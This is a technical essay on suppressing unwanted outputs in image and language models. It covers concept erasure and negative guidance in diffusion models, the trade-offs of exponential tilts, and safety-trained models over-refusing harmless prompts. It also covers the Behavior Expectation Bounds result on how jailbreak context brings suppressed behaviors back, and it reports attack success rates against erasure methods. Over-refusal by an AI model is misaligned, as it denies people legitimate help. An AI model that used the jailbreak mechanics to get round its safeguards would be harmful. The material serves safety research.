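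In the two-mode example, adding noise moves the modes to −2a and +2a and leaves their variance at 1. In the correct noisy target, the concept's share is one part in 9 million at every noise level. Guidance instead uses a density whose components have weights exp(16a²), 2 and 1, the last being the concept's. Halfway, at a = 0.5, the concept's share of that density is 1/57.6, or 1.7%.

How much this matters depends on the sampler. A standard deterministic sampler changes x at the rate (x + diffusion score)/a as a rises. Here the base model's diffusion score is −x + 2a tanh(2ax) and the concept's is 2a − x, so under guidance x changes at the rate

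2(1 + η) tanh(2ax) − 2η.

If we solve this numerically from pure noise at η = 1, every starting point above about 0.90 ends to the right of zero. So 19% of samples end up there, compared with 50% without guidance and about one in 9 million under the tilt. Most of the rest end up around −5. At η = 3, about 2.5% of samples end to the right of zero, and the others land around −12. A sampler that adds fresh noise at each step would give different figures, because the guided scores at successive noise levels don't belong to one consistent noising process.

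Many samples stay in the concept's mode because guidance hardly affects them once they have settled there. For clean images at η = 1, guidance pushes left with a force of 4/(1 + exp(4x)), which is about 4 at x = −2, where the concept is absent, and 0.0013 at x = +2, where it is present. Koulischer and colleagues make the same criticism with pictures of two-dimensional mixtures, but they caution against reading too much into the pictures, since real images have many more dimensions and negative prompts do work in practice.

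One correction replaces the guidance term with the gradient of the log of the correct average. This is hard to estimate because rare clean images with a tiny p(c|x₀) dominate the average. Another correction runs extra steps of Markov chain Monte Carlo at each noise level, making small random moves until the samples follow a chosen density. The sampler could then follow pₐ(x)/pₐ(c|x)^η closely at every level, and at a = 1 that density is the tilt itself. This takes many steps, though, because samples have to cross the gap between modes. *EGLOCE* (Ahn, Yoon and Baik, 2026) credits a 2023 paper, *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle*, with recasting diffusion this way.

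Exclusion doesn't have this problem. The average of 1 − p(c|x₀) is exactly one minus the average of p(c|x₀), so the formula has the same form at every noise level. *Concept Removal Guidance* (Choi, Oh and colleagues, 2026) gives the proof for a model that also follows a user's prompt.

### Training the target into the weights

Anyone who runs an open model can switch off negative guidance, so Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, trained its effect into the network. Their method, Erased Stable Diffusion, needs only the concept's name. It keeps a frozen copy of the original model and trains a second copy. At each update, the second copy generates a partly denoised image from the concept's name. The frozen copy then predicts the noise in it twice, with the name and with an empty prompt. The training target is

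e(x) − η [ e(x|c) − e(x) ],

where e is the frozen copy's noise prediction, and the loss is the squared distance between this target and the trained copy's own prediction for the concept. After 1,000 such updates, a request for the concept produces the negatively guided prediction.

Users normally apply classifier-free guidance to the trained model's predictions. If training leaves the empty-prompt prediction unchanged, substituting the new prediction into the guidance formula gives e(x) − wη [ e(x|c) − e(x) ]. With w = 7.5 and η = 1, a prompt that names the concept therefore has an effective guidance scale of −7.5.

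The weights to train depend on the concept. Cross-attention layers connect the image to the words of the prompt, and changing only these removes a painter's style when the user names the painter. For nudity, which can appear even when the prompt contains no explicit words, Gandikota and colleagues changed the other layers instead.

On 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated 796 images with exposed body parts, according to an automatic detector. Erasure with η = 1 reduced this to 134. Stable Diffusion 2.0, which its developers had trained from scratch on filtered data using 150,000 GPU-hours, produced 417. A model trained on filtered data can be a weak standard for comparison when the filter misses unwanted images.

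Stronger guidance removed more nudity, but with diminishing returns. Settings of η = 1, 3 and 10 erased 83%, 88% and 92% of nudity cases. They also lowered a classifier's accuracy at recognizing ordinary objects in the model's images by 7%, 14% and 34%. If each unit of η had removed 83% of the remaining cases, 0.5% would have been left at η = 3 and about two in 100 million at η = 10. In fact, 12% and 8% were left. Detector errors may account for some of the difference. The rest is consistent with a network that only approximates its training target and a sampler that wouldn't produce the reweighted distribution even with a perfect network.

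Erasing whole object classes worked less evenly. Across ten classes, a classifier recognized the erased object in an average of 12.6% of images that should have shown it, down from 78.2% before erasure. The figure fell to 0.4% for French horns but was still 54.2% for churches, because the model had often removed the crosses and left the building. Accuracy on the other nine classes dropped from 78.2% to 63.2%.

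In a test of erasing artists' styles, 13 people rated on a five-point scale how confident they were that an image was by a given artist. Genuine works averaged only 3.85, and the original model's imitations averaged 3.21. The average fell to 2.22 with an ordinary negative prompt and to 1.12 after erasure.

In 2025 and 2026, researchers used this training target mainly as a baseline. *CRCE* (2025) starts from it but criticizes it for ignoring concepts related to the erased one. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) includes it as a comparison but trains on rewards instead. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (October 2026) still includes it, at a strength of 1.0, among the methods it compares.

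This method transfers poorly to newer architectures. In *FlowErase-OPD*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested it on FLUX, a transformer model that uses flow matching, a relative of diffusion. It reduced the number of detected body parts only from 602 to 419, while their own method, which erased twelve concepts at once, reduced the number to 66.

Steering during sampling is still more widely used. *VideoEraser* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) edits the prompt's internal representation, then pushes a video model's noise prediction away from the concept. *EGLOCE* (Ahn and colleagues) describes hard exclusion as ideal but intractable, and uses an exponential tilt instead. The tilt's score is the cosine similarity between the image and the concept's name, as measured by CLIP, a separate image-and-text network. Cosine similarity stays between −1 and 1, so this tilt always has a finite normalizer,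 unlike division by p(c|x)^η. But *EGLOCE* computes the similarity on a single predicted clean image at each step, so it too uses the weight of the average image in place of the average weight over possible clean images.

### Setting the scale from the concept's presence

Differentiating log(1 − p(c|x)) gives the scale that exclusion requires:

p(c|x) / (1 − p(c|x)).

This is the odds that the image belongs to the concept. Dynamic negative guidance, the method of Koulischer and colleagues, multiplies the usual difference of diffusion scores by these odds, and optionally by a constant. In the two-mode example, the odds are exp(4ax). For a clean image, they are 0.0003 at x = −2, 1 at zero and about 3,000 at x = +2, so the guidance is strong only where the concept is present. The guided score then equals −x − 2a at every noise level, which is the diffusion score of the left-hand mode.

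A diffusion model doesn't output p(c|x) directly, so the method tracks it during sampling, starting from a guess such as 0.01. At each step, the ordinary model and the concept-prompted model both predict the next noisy image. If the actual image lands closer to the concept-prompted model's prediction, the estimated probability rises; otherwise it falls. Koulischer and colleagues damp these updates with a factor they call the temperature, add a small upward bias, and cap the estimate to keep the odds from growing too large.

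The estimate also affects when guidance acts. *VSF* (2025) describes earlier work in which a negative prompt applied near the start of sampling sometimes induced the concept it was meant to prevent. Dynamic guidance with a low starting estimate is nearly inactive at that stage.

The researchers removed one class at a time from models of handwritten digits and small photographs. At settings that removed nearly all forbidden images, dynamic guidance kept better image quality and a more even balance among the remaining classes than a constant scale did. Dynamic guidance still didn't match exclusion exactly. With zeros removed, the digit model produced too many ones and sevens, which look least like a zero, and too few twos and fives.

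An experiment with Stable Diffusion tested whether dynamic guidance switches off when there is nothing to remove. One prompt described a medieval feast, with the unrelated negative prompt "Kids playing football". Constant guidance removed all the people from one picture, probably because of the word "Kids". Dynamic guidance usually left pictures almost unchanged when the negative prompt was unrelated. The experiment covered only five prompts, with settings tuned for each, and no detector checked whether the unwanted objects had gone.

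Choi and colleagues argue that the odds are hard to estimate for open-ended concepts, since "everything except nudity" isn't a coherent category that a model can recognize. Their method, Concept Removal Guidance, measures presence differently. Let e₀, e_p and e_c be the noise predictions for an empty prompt, the user's prompt and the concept. The basic quantity at each step is

‖e_p − e₀‖² − ‖e_p − e_c‖².

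The value at each step is large when the model's prediction for the user's prompt is close to its prediction for the concept and far from its prediction for the empty prompt. The method sums weighted values from the steps so far and adds a look-ahead term based on the predicted clean image. On average, the total estimates log( p(x|c)/p(x) ), which requires neither a starting guess nor a category for everything else.

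If estimated presence is at or below a threshold τ, the sampler follows the user's prompt unchanged. Otherwise, it subtracts ω (e_c − e₀) from the prediction, with

ω = (presence − τ) / ( k ‖e_c − e₀‖² ),

where k is the weight of the look-ahead term. This is the smallest change that brings the estimate down to the threshold. For instance, with a presence of 10, a threshold of 2, k = 1 and a squared distance of 4, ω is 2. In practice, Choi and colleagues multiply ω by a constant above 1, because they found that this removes the concept more reliably.

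Like *TILDE*, the threshold leaves clearly harmless images alone. But the rule limits an estimate at each step and doesn't specify a distribution for the finished images, so no formula gives the residual probability.

### Measured removal and image quality

Choi and colleagues tested nudity removal on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with four public benchmarks of prompts that other researchers had designed to get around safeguards. The table covers three of these benchmarks. An attack succeeds if a detector rates the resulting image as unsafe. They also measured image quality on 1,000 ordinary captions, using FID and CLIP score. FID compares the statistics of the guided model's images with those of the original model's images, so a lower value means that guidance changed ordinary images less. The CLIP score measures how well images match their captions, and higher is better.

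| Method | Attack success, P4D | Attack success, UnlearnAtk | Attack success, MMA-Diff | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 85.4% | 65.5% | 94.9% | 31.10 | – |
| Erased Stable Diffusion | 15.2% | 29.6% | 24.2% | 31.39 | 53.39 |
| Constant negative guidance | 33.8% | 18.3% | 45.3% | 30.49 | 51.74 |
| Dynamic negative guidance | 22.5% | 18.3% | 13.9% | 30.79 | 55.97 |
| Concept Removal Guidance | 2.6% | 5.9% | 16.4% | 30.85 | 36.05 |

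On the P4D and UnlearnAtk benchmarks, attacks succeeded least often against Concept Removal Guidance, which also stayed closest to the original model on ordinary captions. Dynamic guidance blocked slightly more attacks on MMA-Diff. On the three versions of Ring-A-Bell, attacks succeeded 1–2% of the time against Concept Removal Guidance, 17–21% against constant guidance and 20–22% against dynamic guidance.

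The figures for dynamic guidance come from Choi and colleagues' own version, which approximates the combination of prompt and concept differently from the original. Its results also depend heavily on the temperature, which is 1.5 in the table. At 2.0, attack success falls to 12.6%, 7.0% and 7.9%, about half the rate of Concept Removal Guidance on MMA-Diff, but FID rises to 57.25 and the CLIP score drops to 30.53. At a temperature of 0.5, raising the constant in front of the odds from 1 to 10 made attacks more successful.

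The advantage in image quality shrinks on newer models. On Stable Diffusion 3, Concept Removal Guidance had an FID of 35.46, compared with 34.06 for dynamic guidance and 35.83 for constant guidance. Its attack success rates were still lower than those of constant guidance, at 6.0%, 8.5% and 2.4% compared with 13.9%, 20.4% and 9.0%.

Violence was harder to remove than nudity. Under attack, Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced violent images 96–99% of the time without guidance, 35–40% with the dynamic method and 25–30% with Concept Removal Guidance.

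In a test of erasing Van Gogh's style, 30 people chose which of five painters each picture imitated. They picked Van Gogh for 84% of the original model's pictures, 38% under constant guidance, 30% under dynamic guidance and 26% under Concept Removal Guidance. Random guessing would give 20%, so by this test little of the style was still recognizable.

Attack success rates are safer to compare within one paper than across papers. Ahn and colleagues report a 58% success rate for P4D attacks on Erased Stable Diffusion, while Choi and colleagues report 15%, even though both papers use Stable Diffusion 1.4. The prompts also weren't written to target Concept Removal Guidance, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who adapt to it may do better.

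### Subtracting the concept's density

Liao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Signed Rectified Flow*, replace division with subtraction. Their target is

(1 + α) π⁺(x) − α π⁻(x),

where π⁺ is the distribution to promote, π⁻ the one to avoid, and α a positive strength. The result can be negative in places, so it isn't a probability distribution. They prove, under regularity conditions, that a flow model following the corresponding velocities never enters the negative regions. It matches the target on part of the positive region and produces nothing elsewhere.

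Unlike an exponential tilt, this method can reduce an output's probability to exactly zero. In the two-mode example, π⁺ is the base model p and π⁻ is the concept's mode R. With α = 1, the target is 2p − R = L, the same as exclusion. With α = 2, the target is 1.5L − 0.5R, which is negative wherever x exceeds log(3)/4 ≈ 0.27, so the sampler never produces anything there.

Reaching exactly zero also removes part of the harmless mode. Paths in one dimension can't cross, so the samples fill the line from the left until the target's cumulative total reaches 1, at x ≈ −1.57. Everything to the right of that point disappears, including the third of the harmless mode closest to the concept. The other two-thirds stay in place with about three times their former probability, whereas dividing by p(c|x) would have moved them.

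The theorem assumes exact velocities and density ratios. In practice, Liao and colleagues estimate both with trained networks and recommend limiting the guidance scale to prevent numerical problems. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, their method reduced the success rate of adversarial prompts for nudity from 15.2% to 6.3%.

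## How strength trades against damage to other outputs

Raising λ suppresses B further, but it also moves probability among outputs that never showed the behavior. Two formulas give the rate of this shift at any λ.

### Two rates of change

For a single prompt, write Z(λ) for the tilt's normalizer at strength λ. The logarithm of the tilted probability t(y) is then

log t(y) = log p(y|x) + λ r(y) − log Z(λ).

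The derivative of log Z(λ) is the average score under the tilt, E[r], so log t(y) changes at the rate r(y) − E[r]. An output gains probability while its score is above the current average and loses probability while it is below. Multiplying this rate by f(y) t(y) and summing over outputs gives the rate of change for the average of any quantity f:

d E[f] / dλ = E[f r] − E[f] E[r] = Cov(f, r).

This covariance is computed under the model tilted at its current strength, whereas the formula from Shapira and colleagues compares the final tilted model with the base model in one step.

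The KL divergence from the base model is λ E[r] − log Z(λ). Since E[r] itself grows at the rate Cov(r, r) = Var(r), the divergence grows at the rate

d KL / dλ = E[r] + λ Var(r) − E[r] = λ Var(r).

Let A be a set of harmless outputs. As the tilt strength λ increases, the probability of A changes at a rate equal to its current probability times the difference between the average score in A and the average score overall. The overall average rises with λ, so a harmless set with a middling score can gain probability at first and then lose it as the tilt gets stronger.

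The second formula implies that the divergence stops growing once all the remaining outputs have the same score. In the poem example, every harmless reply scores 0, so the divergence never exceeds −log 0.95 ≈ 0.051 nats, however strong the tilt. If harmless outputs have different scores, a stronger tilt keeps shifting probability among them until only the highest-scoring ones are left. Negative guidance can keep displacing harmless images as its strength grows because its score has no maximum. Tempering is a tilt with score −log p(y|x), so it takes probability from correct answers to which the model gave high probability.

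If f is the true quality of an output, the first formula also gives the best strength. Average quality rises with strength while quality and score have a positive covariance, and it peaks where the covariance reaches zero. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* proves this condition for softened best-of-n selection and uses it to choose λ. In one test, the researchers reversed the relation between score and quality for the top-scoring 5% of 60,000 replies. For n of about 50 or more, choosing λ by this rule gave roughly 10% more true reward than always returning the top-scoring reply. The paper also states that average quality can have only one turning point as strength increases, but this requires a further assumption, such as quality having a single peak as a function of the score. If quality is good at medium scores, poor at high scores and excellent at the very top, the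 average can rise, fall and rise again.

### A target and its neighbor

Suppose a detector assigns each of an image model's outputs a value for evidence of a target concept. In this invented example, the 2% of outputs that show the concept get 0.9, the 8% that show something harmless but somewhat similar get 0.3, and the remaining 90% get 0. Each output's score is the negative of its evidence. In the last two columns, the penalty applies only to evidence above 0.4.

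| | Evidence | Base model | λ = 5 | λ = 10 | Threshold 0.4, λ = 9 | Threshold 0.4, λ = 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.9 | 2% | 0.024% | 0.0003% | 0.023% | 0.0003% |
| Neighbor | 0.3 | 8% | 1.9% | 0.44% | 8.2% | 8.2% |
| Everything else | 0 | 90% | 98.0% | 99.6% | 91.8% | 91.8% |
| KL divergence (nats) | | 0 | 0.055 | 0.088 | 0.019 | 0.020 |

At λ = 5, the weights are exp(−4.5) ≈ 0.011 for the target and exp(−1.5) ≈ 0.22 for the neighbor. The weighted base probabilities sum to 0.918, and dividing each by that sum gives the table's entries.

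The neighbor has a third of the target's evidence, so its odds relative to everything else fall by the cube root of the target's factor. When the target's odds fall a thousandfold, the neighbor's fall tenfold. In absolute terms, though, the neighbor loses more probability than the target from the start. At λ = 0, the average evidence is 0.042, so the neighbor's probability falls at a rate of 0.08 × (0.3 − 0.042) ≈ 0.021 per unit of λ, compared with 0.017 for the target. Between λ = 5 and λ = 10, the neighbor loses 63 times as much probability as the target. By λ = 5, the neighbor also causes most of the growth in divergence, because it accounts for 88% of the variance.

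Penalizing only the part of the score above a threshold between 0.3 and 0.9 fixes this. With a threshold of 0.4, the target's excess is 0.5, so the tilt needs a higher λ to suppress the target as much as before. But the neighbor and all other outputs now have the same score, so they keep their relative odds. The divergence stays close to −log 0.98, the value for conditioning.

The threshold also exempts any images of the target whose evidence falls below it. If a tenth of the target images scored 0.35, the penalty would not apply to them, and the target would still make up about 0.2% of outputs at any strength. Lowering the threshold would reduce this missed-output floor but expose more harmless images to the penalty.

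### TILDE's target

George and colleagues derive their method, *TILDE*, by finding the model with the smallest KL divergence from the base model, averaged over prompts, among all models whose average concept evidence is at most a limit δ. The solution is an exponential tilt with the same strength for all prompts. By the first formula above, average evidence falls as the strength increases, at a rate equal to the variance of the evidence, so only one strength meets the limit exactly. In the example, a limit of 0.006 requires λ ≈ 5. If the base model already meets the limit, the best strength is zero.

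A limit on average evidence doesn't distinguish the target from its neighbor. In the example, the neighbor contributes 0.024 of the initial average of 0.042, more than the target. *TILDE* therefore replaces raw evidence with a thresholded penalty. Let s be the average cosine similarity that CLIP finds between an image and a few short descriptions of the concept. The penalty is zero for s ≤ τ, and otherwise

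k [ exp(α(s − τ)) − 1 ],

where k sets the strength. George and colleagues use α = 10 and set τ so that 90–95% of ordinary images fall below it, which works out at 0.20 to 0.22.

They tried k = 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 and kept the smallest value that reliably removed the concept, but they report no results for individual values. The formula suggests the choice matters a lot. Suppose 97% of the base model's images for a prompt about the cartoon character Pikachu show Pikachu, each with s = 0.32, and τ is 0.22. At k = 5, each of those images gets a weight of exp(−8.6) ≈ 0.00019, and reweighting leaves Pikachu in 0.6% of images. At k = 2 it leaves Pikachu in 51%, and at k = 1 in 85%. If training with k = 2 or lower removed nearly every Pikachu, it removed far more than the formula specifies.

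### Carrying the tilt through the denoising steps

The penalty applies only to finished images. To carry its effect back through the denoising steps, *TILDE* uses a continuation weight F for each partly denoised image, which is the average final weight, exp(−penalty), of the images the original model could still make from it. At each step, the fine-tuned model should multiply the original probability of moving to a next state by

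F(next state) / F(current state).

Suppose a noisy image is equally likely to become state A, from which every final image has weight 1, or state B, from which every final image has weight 0.01. Then F is 0.505 now, 1 in A and 0.01 in B. The new probabilities are 0.5 × 1/0.505 ≈ 0.99 for A and 0.5 × 0.01/0.505 ≈ 0.01 for B, the same as if the final images had been tilted directly. Over many steps, the intermediate values of F cancel, leaving the final weight divided by the value of F at the initial noise. If that initial value is the same for all noise, the finished images follow the tilt. Treating it as the same is a reasonable approximation when the sampler adds fresh randomness at each step, as *TILDE*'s does.

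F averages the weights of possible final images, which ordinary guidance does incorrectly. Nobody can compute F directly, so *TILDE* learns the gradient of its logarithm. It starts from the gradient of the penalty on a one-step guess at the clean image and trains a small network to supply the rest of the correction. A loss penalizes the squared difference between the learned gradient and the change fine-tuning has made to the model's diffusion score. George and colleagues prove that the tilt follows if the ratios are exactly right. They don't claim that training makes the ratios exact, or that matching gradients alone would guarantee this.

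### Forgetting and retention

The main experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.5. A vision-language model answered yes-or-no questions about whether each image showed a given concept. Each table cell gives three percentages: the share of images free of the erased concept, accuracy on related concepts such as other cartoon characters, and accuracy on unrelated concepts. The original model's overall accuracy was 89%. FADE is the sum of the KL divergences in both directions between the edited model and a retain-only model, and lower is better. The table shows six of the ten earlier methods, including whichever of the two versions of Erased Stable Diffusion retained other concepts better.

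| Method | Objects | Characters | Styles | FADE | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erased Stable Diffusion | 74 / 58 / 79 | 97 / 36 / 77 | 55 / 81 / 84 | 254 | 10.0 |
| UCE | 62 / 87 / 83 | 92 / 57 / 67 | 29 / 93 / 87 | 138 | 14.8 |
| Concept Ablation | 61 / 91 / 90 | 97 / 59 / 87 | 86 / 72 / 87 | 152 | 7.3 |
| MACE | 44 / 79 / 83 | 99 / 17 / 22 | 100 / 3 / 1 | 67,370 | 181.1 |
| DUO | 91 / 76 / 88 | 97 / 46 / 86 | 56 / 49 / 87 | 358 | 9.0 |
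| Scissorhands | 84 / 30 / 35 | 85 / 34 / 32 | 80 / 17 / 30 | 150 | 171.3 |
| *TILDE* | 97 / 72 / 86 | 99 / 64 / 87 | 88 / 76 / 84 | 130 | 9.6 |

*TILDE* is the only method here that removes concepts well in all three categories without large losses elsewhere. Its advantage is smaller against the best alternative in each category. DUO comes close on objects and Concept Ablation on styles, and Concept Ablation also has a lower FID than *TILDE*. In further tests on four versions of Stable Diffusion, at most 1% of *TILDE*'s images still showed Pikachu after its removal.

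The FADE column is weaker evidence because Scissorhands gets 150, close to *TILDE*'s 130, even though it draws unrelated subjects correctly only about a third of the time. The retain-only models in this comparison also aren't free of the erased styles. George and colleagues made them by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 on a dataset without the style, but Stable Diffusion 1.5 could already imitate Van Gogh.

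Their experiments on Pikachu varied one part of the method at a time:

| Variant | Free of Pikachu | Related concepts | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TILDE* | 99% | 76% | 88% |
| No threshold | 100% | 8% | 49% |
| Reward maximization with the same penalty | 98% | 61% | 33% |
| No learned correction | 97% | 72% | 83% |
| Added training on related prompts | 99% | 84% | 88% |

Removing the threshold had the effect expected from the neighbor example, but on a much larger scale. Part of the damage may come from a stronger penalty. If removing the threshold meant setting τ to zero, the penalty on an image with s = 0.32 would also have grown about fourteenfold. Raising τ from a low value to 0.22 improved retention with little loss of forgetting. Above 0.22, forgetting declined sharply. Reward maximization collapsed onto a narrow set of Pikachu-free images, much like Dymetman's toy model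 at small β.

Related concepts still lost accuracy under the full method, even though a tilt leaves the relative odds of images below the threshold unchanged. Some related images probably exceed the threshold and receive a penalty. The rest of the loss comes from training, because all prompts share the same weights. Adding related prompts to the training data raised accuracy from 76% to 84% without changing the penalty, which supports this second explanation.

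### Where the freed probability should go

A thresholded tilt, like conditioning, divides the probability it removes among the other outputs in proportion to their original probabilities. A retain-only model might divide it differently.

*Unlearning Isn't Forgetting* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram, 2025) measured the difference in image classifiers, which are simple enough to retrain. Its main example removes the class "automobile" from a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. Conditioning deletes that class and rescales the probabilities of the other nine. A network retrained without automobiles, however, classifies most automobiles as trucks.

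Suppose the original network gives a photograph of a car probabilities of 0.980 for automobile, 0.010 for truck, 0.006 for ship and 0.004 for cat. Deleting automobile and rescaling the rest gives truck only 0.5, ship 0.3 and cat 0.2. The original network had learned to distinguish cars from trucks, so its small leftover probabilities are weak evidence of how a network that had not learned this would answer.

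Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues correct for this by shifting the rescaled distribution toward classes similar to the deleted one. They weight each remaining class by exp(λ s), where s is the similarity between its final-layer weights and those of the deleted class. In the example, with λ = 10 and invented similarities of 0.3 for truck, 0.1 for ship and 0 for cat, the probabilities become 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. They then fine-tune the network on photographs of the deleted class to match the reweighted distribution.

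The test fits a simple detector to separate truck images from all others using only the network's raw score for "truck", then counts how many automobile images the detector classifies as trucks. An unlearned network should match the retrained one in that number.

| Network | Automobiles that pass as trucks | Accuracy on the other nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained without automobiles | 90.1% | 94.58% |
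| Delete and rescale (λ = 0) | 47.2% | 94.35% |
| λ = 5 | 76.1% | 94.37% |
| λ = 10 | 82.1% | 94.28% |
| λ = 15 | 87.8% | 93.78% |
| λ = 20 | 98.6% | 77.67% |

Accuracy on automobiles was zero at every setting, so the usual measure of forgetting doesn't distinguish these networks. The aim is to match a pass rate of 90.1%, and λ = 15 comes closest. The researchers describe λ = 20 as the most robust because it has the highest pass rate, but it overshoots the target. They used λ = 10 for their other experiments.

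A stronger statistical test distinguished even the tilted networks from retrained ones 71% of the time, where chance would be 50%. The figure was 73% for networks given ordinary fine-tuning on the remaining classes, and above 90% for several other methods.

Where the removed probability should go depends on why the developer is removing the behavior. A developer who wants a model to stop drawing one character while changing as little else as possible should prefer the proportional split. A developer who wants to hide that the model ever learned the character would have to make it imitate a retain-only model. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues suggest extending their tilt to image models by blending the images of similar concepts, but they haven't tested this.

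### Refusals that spread to harmless prompts

Safety training for language models usually moves probability from harmful answers to refusals. That is the intended result on harmful prompts, and a tilt with a correct score would barely change the answers to harmless prompts. Yet trained models often refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as the common programming question "How to kill a python process". The formula for a single prompt doesn't predict this over-refusal, which is a collateral shift across prompts.

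In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three small models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 toxic prompts paired with refusals. Two models came to refuse over 90% of toxic prompts, and the third 75%, but refusals of harmless prompts that resembled toxic ones rose to more than 20%. The two rates rose together during training. In one model, the probability of refusing to describe how a hurricane forms reached about 10% partway through training.

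The researchers trace this to shared weights. Training a model to refuse one prompt changes its answer to another roughly in proportion to how similarly the weights affect the two. By this measure, toxic prompts and their look-alikes stayed very similar throughout training. The comparison used only 25 prompts of each type, but *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) also finds that models that suppress unsafe answers more strongly tend to refuse similarly worded harmless requests.

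The role of strength is easier to see in steering, where researchers add a fixed vector to a model's internal activations while it writes. If they add the vector just before the last layer, it shifts each token's raw score by a fixed amount, which is an exponential tilt of the next-token distribution. Researchers usually add it at a middle layer, so steering is only loosely comparable to an exponential tilt.

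In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) steered a model along eleven refusal directions. In every case, refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rose together as steering strength increased, until both were close to their maximum. The gap between them was widest at intermediate strengths.

A simple calculation gives the same pattern. Suppose a model refuses 50% of harmful prompts and 1% of harmless ones, and steering adds the same amount to the log-odds of refusal on every prompt.

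| Added log-odds | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1% | 49 points |
| 2 | 88% | 7% | 81 points |
| 5 | 99.3% | 60% | 39 points |
| 8 | 99.97% | 97% | 3 points |

Past the best strength, nearly all the additional refusals are on harmless prompts, because harmful ones have little left to gain.

In *OPIUM* (2026), a refusal vector reduced a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model's compliance with harmful requests from 32.5% to 14.1%. It also reduced full compliance with harmless but sensitive-sounding requests from 56.3% to 38.4%. The vector multiplied the odds of compliance by 0.34 for harmful requests and 0.48 for harmless ones, so it distinguished only weakly between the two. The paper's own method raised full compliance with harmless requests to 61.3%, above the original model's rate, but the model still answered 27.5% of harmful requests,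 so most of the safety gain was lost.

### Lost reasoning ability

Safety training can also make models worse at unrelated tasks. *Safety Tax* (2025) trained reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, to refuse harmful requests directly. Accuracy on reasoning benchmarks fell by 15.2 points for a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and by 14.6 for another model, LIMO. Training on a second safety dataset reduced accuracy less but also restored less safety.

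Refusals don't necessarily cause these losses. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) rewrote safety examples to resemble the model's own writing. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the originals, this raised average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% for one dataset and 21.2% for another, while safety held up. The loss of reasoning ability also correlated with how far the training examples were from the model's own distribution. Much of the damage therefore seems to come from imitating unfamiliar text. Reweighting toward safe replies the model already produces would not require such imitation. *SAVeR²* (November 2026) defines the safety tax as the drop in reasoning performance from the base model and tries to avoid it with rewards that a program can check.

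## How context can bring a suppressed behavior back

The residual probability of an unwanted behavior depends on p(B|x), the base model's chance of producing it on a given prompt. That chance may be 1% on a typical prompt, but people who want the behavior can look for prompts, called jailbreaks, that make it far more likely. The opening of an answer is also context for the rest of it, so an opening that leads toward the behavior can bring it back even when the prompt stays the same.

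### A model as a mixture of two parts

In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) prove that, under certain assumptions, if a model still gives a behavior positive probability, some prompt can bring that behavior back. Their framework, Behavior Expectation Bounds, scores each sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) and describes a model by the average score of its next sentence.

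They treat the model's distribution over text as a mixture,

P(s) = α P₋(s) + (1 − α) P₊(s),

where P₋ is an ill-behaved part, P₊ is a well-behaved part, and α is the weight of the ill-behaved part before any prompt. The two parts might correspond to abusive and polite sources in the training data. Any distribution can be split in two, so the substance of the theorem lies in its assumptions about the parts.

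By Bayes' rule, a prompt s changes the odds of the ill-behaved part to

[ α/(1 − α) ] × P₋(s)/P₊(s).

Let d be the distinguishability of the two parts. For text drawn from P₋, each additional sentence raises the logarithm of P₋(s)/P₊(s) by more than d on average. So among texts of n sentences, at least one has a log ratio above dn. A prompt of

(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4) / d

sentences is then enough to bring the model's average score below γ + ε, where γ is a negative number that the average score of P₋ never exceeds on any prompt. At that length, the well-behaved part has a weight of less than ε/4.

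Suppose α = exp(−20), about two in a billion, and d = 10. One sentence can raise the odds of the ill-behaved part to about 1 in 22,000. A second can make the two parts equally likely, and a third can reduce the odds of the well-behaved part to about 1 in 22,000.

From experiments with Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimate that log 1/α is between 18 and 30 and d is between 5 and 20. With ε = 0.1, the formula gives lengths of 1.1 to 6.7 sentences. If a developer multiplies α by a further exp(−20), the same factor that a score gap of 2 gives at β = 0.1, the behavior becomes 485 million times rarer. In this model, that adds very little protection because it increases the length by only 20/d sentences, which is one sentence if d = 20 and four if d = 5.

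Best-of-n selection helps even less. It returns an ill-behaved reply only if all n draws come from the ill-behaved part, but that becomes nearly certain once the weight of the well-behaved part is well below 1/n. The context needed to bring the behavior back grows by (log n)/d, which is less than one sentence for n = 100. Standing instructions to behave well help more, because the required context grows in proportion to their length. In a conversation, the model's own well-behaved replies also count as evidence for the well-behaved part. The last two results need extra assumptions about how much the two parts can differ.

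### The test on Llama 2

Nobody knows how to extract the two parts from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues used proxies. They fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B chat to display an unwanted trait and treated it as the ill-behaved part. To estimate d, they used the original chat model as the well-behaved part. They tested two traits this way, low agreeableness and hostility to immigration.

If the theory is right, the KL divergence from the ill-behaved proxy to the chat model should start near log 1/α and fall by about d with each sentence of ill-behaved context. For agreeableness, the fitted line reached zero after about three sentences. The researchers also classified the chat model's replies by hand, and these turned bad after a similar amount of context. A standard instruction to behave well delayed the change by about one sentence.

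The pretrained Llama 2, which had no safety training, gave some bad replies after a single sentence, while the chat model still gave only good ones. The pretrained model's estimated d was 1 to 2, about a fifth of the chat model's. Wolf and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may lower α while raising d, which would make a behavior rarer but easier to bring back with the right context. The evidence for this is weak because the two tests used differently formatted text.

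The test is also narrow. The theory and the hand classification cover only the first sentence of each reply, and context may affect personality traits and dangerous instructions differently.

### Why a tilt can resist the same context

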